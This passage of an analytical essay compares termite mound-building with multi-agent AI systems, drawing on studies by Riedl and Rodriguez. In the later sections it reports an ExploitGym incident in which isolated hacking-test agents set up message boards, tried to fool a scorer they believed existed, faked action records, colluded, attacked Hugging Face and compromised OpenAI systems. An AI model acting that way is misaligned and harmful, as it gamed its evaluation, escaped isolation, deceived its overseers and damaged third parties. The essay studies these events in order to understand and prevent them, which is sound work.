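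A sandbox economy also relies on a market, which selects among services. If the market pays services by the click, the ones that get clicks will stay in business, and over time they will fill the sandbox, even if every service passes its safety tests. The designers can log every transaction and still miss this, because each one may look fine on its own. They would have to measure results that the market doesn't pay for, such as how long people spend on the site and how worried they are afterwards, and change the payments if those results get worse.

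## What the termite case supports about composite AI systems

Termites show that a group can produce a well-fitted result that none of its members has in mind. Some engineers who build groups of AI agents cite Grassé and hope for a similar result. Their systems share a mechanism with termites, but there are many more places where a goal could be located in a group of AI agents than in a colony.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

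Many composite AI systems coordinate through traces, as the news site's services did through their shared file. A termite's pellet can only make a worker more likely to drop another pellet, and it carries no information about what the pellets are for. Agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, leave each other sentences, so one agent can write down a goal and another can read it, adopt it, object to it or replace it. A composite system can therefore acquire a goal in minutes and lose it when someone deletes a line, while the responses of termite workers change only over generations, as colonies succeed or fail.

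Unlike a termite worker, a language model also has broad knowledge of the things people plan for. A model that fixes one slot in a timetable can explain what timetables are for. The argument about mounds relies on nobody in the colony having the result in mind, which is often untrue of AI systems. Several parts of the system may have it in mind, and so may the person who wrote their instructions.

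The other big difference is selection. Termites were shaped by millions of years of competition between colonies, while most composite AI systems have undergone very little selection as wholes. Developers train each model for months, mostly on work it does alone, and then someone connects five of them in an afternoon and tries a few arrangements. If the combined system suits its use from the first day, selection of the whole can't be the reason. More likely, the designer arranged it that way or the parts understood the task. Neither can explain a mound, but they are the first explanations to check for an AI system.

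### Training a group on a shared reward

Developers can give a group of agents something closer to the termites' history. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs a model many times and strengthens whatever it did in the runs that earned a high reward. The program can also run several agents together and give each of them the same reward for the group's result. In the simplest textbook method, the weights θᵢ of agent *i* change after each run by

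Δθᵢ = η (R − b) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

R is the group's reward, *b* is the average reward so far, and η sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did (aᵢ) when it next sees the same thing (sᵢ). The agent need not see R or anything else about the group. After one good run, the program also strengthens the habits of members that contributed nothing. Over many runs these undeserved changes average out, and the habits that raised R remain. *Macrotermes* workers acquired their responses in much the same way, because workers don't breed, so their responses could spread only through the colony's success.

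Suppose answering another agent's question lowers the answering agent's chance of passing its test by 2 percentage points and raises the asking agent's chance by 10. If the program rewards each agent for its own result, training discourages answering. If both agents receive the average of their two results, answering raises the reward by 4 points, and training encourages it. An agent could learn to help others even though nobody told it to and nothing inside it represents the group's average.

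The comparison with termites is therefore closest for groups that developers have trained on a shared reward. If such a group reliably produces some result, training may well have selected for it, even if no member mentions that result. We would then learn little about what the group does by inspecting its members one at a time.

### Ten guessers and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested when a group of agents becomes more than a collection of individuals, using a game that other researchers had devised for people. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's numbers and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

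Identical players do badly at this. Suppose the target is 237 and all ten agents search by halving the range. They all guess 25, which totals 250 and is too high. Their next guesses are 12, 18, 21 and 23, all too low, and then 24, which totals 240 and is too high again. Ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so they never reach 237. Seven agents guessing 24 and three guessing 23 would reach it, but they can't discuss who should guess which number. Groups of people manage by settling into complementary roles.

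Riedl ran 200 groups of agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under each of three sets of instructions. The first only explained the game and recommended halving the range. The second also gave every agent an invented personality. The third gave them personalities too, and asked them to think about what the others might guess and to complement those guesses.

He measured synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. If we toss two coins and ask whether they match, either coin alone tells us nothing, and the two together settle the question. That is one bit of synergy. One of Riedl's tests uses the group's error V, the difference between its total and the target, and each agent's guess X:

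S = I(V_t ; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t} ; V_{t+1})

Here I(A; B) is the number of bits that A gives about B, and the sum covers all the agents *k*. S is positive if the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what the agents' guesses give separately. The test is strict because the sum counts shared information repeatedly. If ten agents each gave the same bit about the next error, and the group's present error also gave one bit, S would be 1 − 10 = −9.

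Pooled together, the groups scored above shuffled versions of their own data under all three sets of instructions. This result depends on the pooled tests, because only about 3.5% of single groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would produce. On a different measure, which looks at pairs of agents, about 32% of groups passed. Groups whose agents thought about the others had the lowest pass rate on this measure, 18%, compared with 37% for groups given the plain instructions. But they were the only groups in which three agents' guesses together reliably predicted the next error. They didn't win significantly more often than the other groups.

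Riedl concludes that instructions can turn an aggregate into a collective. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites his study to argue that claims about emergence need this kind of measurement. There is decent evidence of some coordination, but the measures disagree too much to rank the three sets of instructions with confidence.

The study is less helpful on goals, because Riedl told every agent in the main experiment from the start, "Your goal is to help your group sum to the mystery number." The agents worked out at most a division of labour for themselves, and in one condition the instructions had suggested even that. Synergy doesn't indicate a goal either, since two coins have it without having a goal. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition into synergy.

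He repeated the experiment with four other models. The smallest mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Agents using Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly as they tried to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback, which is a kind of failure termites don't have.

### Pressure on a shared timetable

Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, borrowed more directly from Grassé. His agents, all small language models, fill a week's timetable of meetings in shared rooms without sending one another messages. A program divides the timetable into 20 blocks of two hours and gives each block a score, which he calls pressure:

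P = 1.0 × gaps + 2.0 × overlaps + 0.5 × unevenness

Gaps are the share of empty slots, overlaps are the number of people with two meetings at once, and unevenness is the variance in room use. A block with 20% of its slots empty, three double bookings and an unevenness of 0.1 has a pressure of 6.25. Agents propose changes to blocks with high pressure. The program tries each change on a copy of the timetable and keeps only changes that lower the pressure. The program's record that a block is in good shape fades over time, like a scent, so agents can turn to that block again.

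Rodriguez compared five strategies on 270 timetables each. The pressure system solved 48.5% of them. Agents that discussed their changes solved 11.1%, and a single agent that always worked on the worst block solved 1.5%. Two cruder strategies solved 0.4% each. He takes this as evidence that coordination through a shared object works better than explicit coordination.

But the agent that always chose the worst block often failed because it kept returning to the same block, which it couldn't improve. In 180 of its 270 trials, it never made an accepted change. The pressure system worked on several blocks at once. It also did about as well with one agent as with two or four, solving 25 of 30 easy timetables with one, 28 with two and 25 with four. Grassé's termites built nothing when their groups were too small, but this system didn't need a group to work.

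Rodriguez writes that agents of this kind should not need explicit goals. But his own system has its goal written into the pressure formula, which he designed by hand, into the check that rejects any change that raises the pressure, and into the agents' instructions, which include the line "Goal: Schedule meetings to minimize gaps and avoid conflicts." All five strategies used the same instructions, so this line can't explain why one did better, but it does mean that every agent was told the goal.

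He also proves that the system must settle. A change to one block doesn't affect the pressure of the others, so each accepted change lowers the blocks' combined pressure by at least some minimum δ. The combined pressure can't fall below zero, so if it starts at P₀, there can be at most P₀/δ accepted changes. With a starting pressure of 50 and a minimum of 0.5, the limit is 100 changes. The system settles like Nagel's marble in its bowl, except that Rodriguez designed the pressures that make it settle.

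The person who designed the bowl had a goal, as the user of the TERMES robots did. Someone could find out which of the three written versions of that goal governs the system by changing one and leaving the other two as they are. Suppose the formula rewarded empty slots while the agents were still instructed to fill them. The check would reject most of their proposals, and the timetable would hardly change. The formula can block the agents' proposals, but it can't produce a timetable by itself.

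Rodriguez says that agents can fail, join or leave the system without disrupting it. That is plausible, but he tested only fixed groups of one, two and four. The closest thing to replacing an agent is a rule that brings in a larger model after 21 rounds without progress. The new model keeps the same timetable, as we would expect if the goal is in the formula.

### What the agents on the message board were after

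In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the others, on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. About 1,200 agents left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

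Two reports from August describe what the agents were doing. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that agents write out before they act, while termite researchers have never had a comparable record.

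According to METR, the designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the specified way. Agents stuck on such a target often looked for a way to pass anyway. The agent that started the main message board was asking for ideas about its own impossible task. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Many spent the next few days trying to fool it.

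METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says they inferred that solutions to their tasks might be there. Both reports attribute the attack to the agents' aim of passing the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while its technical report calls them a byproduct of trying to solve those tasks. The two descriptions are compatible because the test required one kind of solution, and the agents were trying to pass.

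The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI never ran a check of that kind, so an agent could have passed by submitting its string. Someone who knew only what the agents needed would not have predicted that they would spend days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. To predict that, they would also have to know what the agents had told one another. The aim of the work depended on a shared belief that the agents had put into words, so this is a clear case of a represented goal.

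The best evidence of an aim beyond each agent's own score is that some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their runs but might teach the others something. Other agents looked for volunteers with little budget left. One told a candidate that it had nothing more to lose and that its help would save hundreds. An agent that cared only about its own test would have no reason to agree.

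Still, individual agents held and stated these aims, even though the aims were about the group. In messages to one another, agents had proposed, assigned and explained the large projects that METR describes. None of the investigators' seven questions was about a goal of the group itself, so their report is limited evidence that the group had none.

Nobody seems to have planned the attack at first, and the agent that handed out the most work early on never made it a priority. On the morning of 11 July one agent posted a first success, and within hours participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%, although some may have joined only briefly. Successes attracted more agents, who produced more successes, much as a clump of pellets attracts workers that add more pellets. Unlike termites, these agents could read why the others were taking part. METR reports that they recognised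 the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the cheating research and were inclined to help their "peers".

Statements like these could be lies. At least 7% of the transcripts contain faked records of actions, though METR found only small tests of the technique. Agents apparently didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning, which makes the reasoning more believable than the rest. The investigators' reading of it is less reliable, because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the agents' point of view and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

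Selection may also have shaped these agents a little, as it shaped termites. OpenAI dates the first notes between agents to May, when an agent in a training run left a request for a missing file. OpenAI trained the model behind most of July's activity while an unintended message board existed. If reading the board helped agents earn reward, training would have strengthened the habit of reading and asking. It would have strengthened the habit of answering only if agents shared some of the reward or earned it for helping. One researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but this was outside the scope of the investigation.

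### Two ways to misread a group

The transcripts suggest that the 700 agents converged on Hugging Face within a day as a means to a pass mark, though someone who saw only the convergence might conclude that they had set out to harm the company. The difference matters for prevention. If the agents had wanted to harm Hugging Face, protecting it would have left them looking for another way to do so. Since they wanted to pass, removing the impossible tasks would take away much of the motive, although better isolation would still be necessary. Someone impressed by Rodriguez's timetables might make a similar mistake, looking for a purpose in the agents' interaction and overlooking the formula.

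The opposite mistake is to decide that a system is safe because no part of it states a harmful goal. A reviewer who read the ExploitGym instructions would have found nothing about Hugging Face. Every agent had a permitted task, and the agents METR quotes don't express a wish to damage the company for its own sake. The reviewer could have judged each set of instructions correctly and still missed the danger.

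OpenAI came close to this mistake in June. A monitoring tool raised an alert on the 27th, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

Rodriguez describes a similar risk in his own design. The check examines one change at a time, so a series of approved changes can still leave the whole inconsistent or exploit a weakness in the formula that appears only after several steps. Some termites damage buildings, though no worker needs to intend it. Whether a group is safe depends on what it does, so inspecting its members' goals can supplement testing the whole group but can't replace it.

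### What would show a goal in the whole

The best evidence that the group as a whole has a goal would be that it returns to the same outcome after someone replaces its parts, blocks their usual methods or gives them new instructions. This test is based on Nagel's criteria of persistence and plasticity. But a group can also return to an outcome because one part, or every part, has that goal.

Riedl's game would be a good place to test whether a group compensates for a blocked agent. Suppose a group has reached 237 and the researchers then fix one agent's number at 50. The other nine would now need to total 187, for example with seven saying 21 and two saying 20. If the group got back to 237, it would have compensated for the blocked agent. But every agent has read that its goal is to help the group reach the number, so we would learn only that the goal is somewhere in the system.

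The researchers could then delete that sentence from all ten sets of instructions and leave only the advice to go lower after "too high" and higher after "too low". If the group still reached 237, the feedback would be what guided it there. The program that gives the feedback stores the number 237, and if someone changed it to 180, the group's total would presumably change to match. The goal would therefore be in the program, like the temperature setting on a thermostat.

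The table shows what we expect to happen to the original outcome in a system with a scoring or feedback program, depending on where the goal is. We assume that agents can still see the results of their work.

| What researchers change | Goal only in the program | Same goal in every agent | Goal in the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, for a different model | Returns | Returns | Returns |
| The goal sentence, deleted from all agents at once | Returns | Does not return | Returns |
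| The program | Follows the new program | Returns | Returns |

Swapping one agent at a time is the easiest test, but it can't distinguish the three cases. Researchers also have to change what the agents have in common, including any shared file. If the outcome survives all these changes, and the group returns to it by a method it hadn't used before, the best explanation is that the group as a whole has a goal. People who think a goal must be represented somewhere would still want to know where this one is.

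OpenAI ran a rough version of this test by accident. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the service that agents had been using as a message board, which erased all the messages, and it closed the loopholes it had found. It then replaced the agents with new ones. By 8 July the new agents were exchanging messages by other methods. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that another group had started one a few hours earlier.

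That looks like a pass, but OpenAI had kept the same test, including its impossible tasks, and the model behind most of the activity had trained while an earlier message board existed. Similarly, a termite colony rebuilds the same mound when the site hasn't changed. The tendency to leave notes more likely comes from the model, which every agent shares, than from the group. To check, OpenAI could give the same tasks to a version of the model trained without a message board, and give the original model only solvable tasks.

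Another accidental test came early on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, probably because of some outside process. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by then. Before that, the agent that handed out the most work early on had already become less central. Its share of all assignments had fallen from about 20% to about 5%, and others had taken over much of the coordinating. After the mass stop, activity on the board dropped and was still low when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

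The group could therefore do without one coordinator, but it didn't recover from losing all of them along with many other members. The agents had also learned little about the scorer from the attack, and that alone may have been enough to end it. OpenAI says agents went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July. In a sealed copy of the environment, a cleaner test would stop only the coordinators and record whether the remaining agents resume the shared projects or return to their own tasks.
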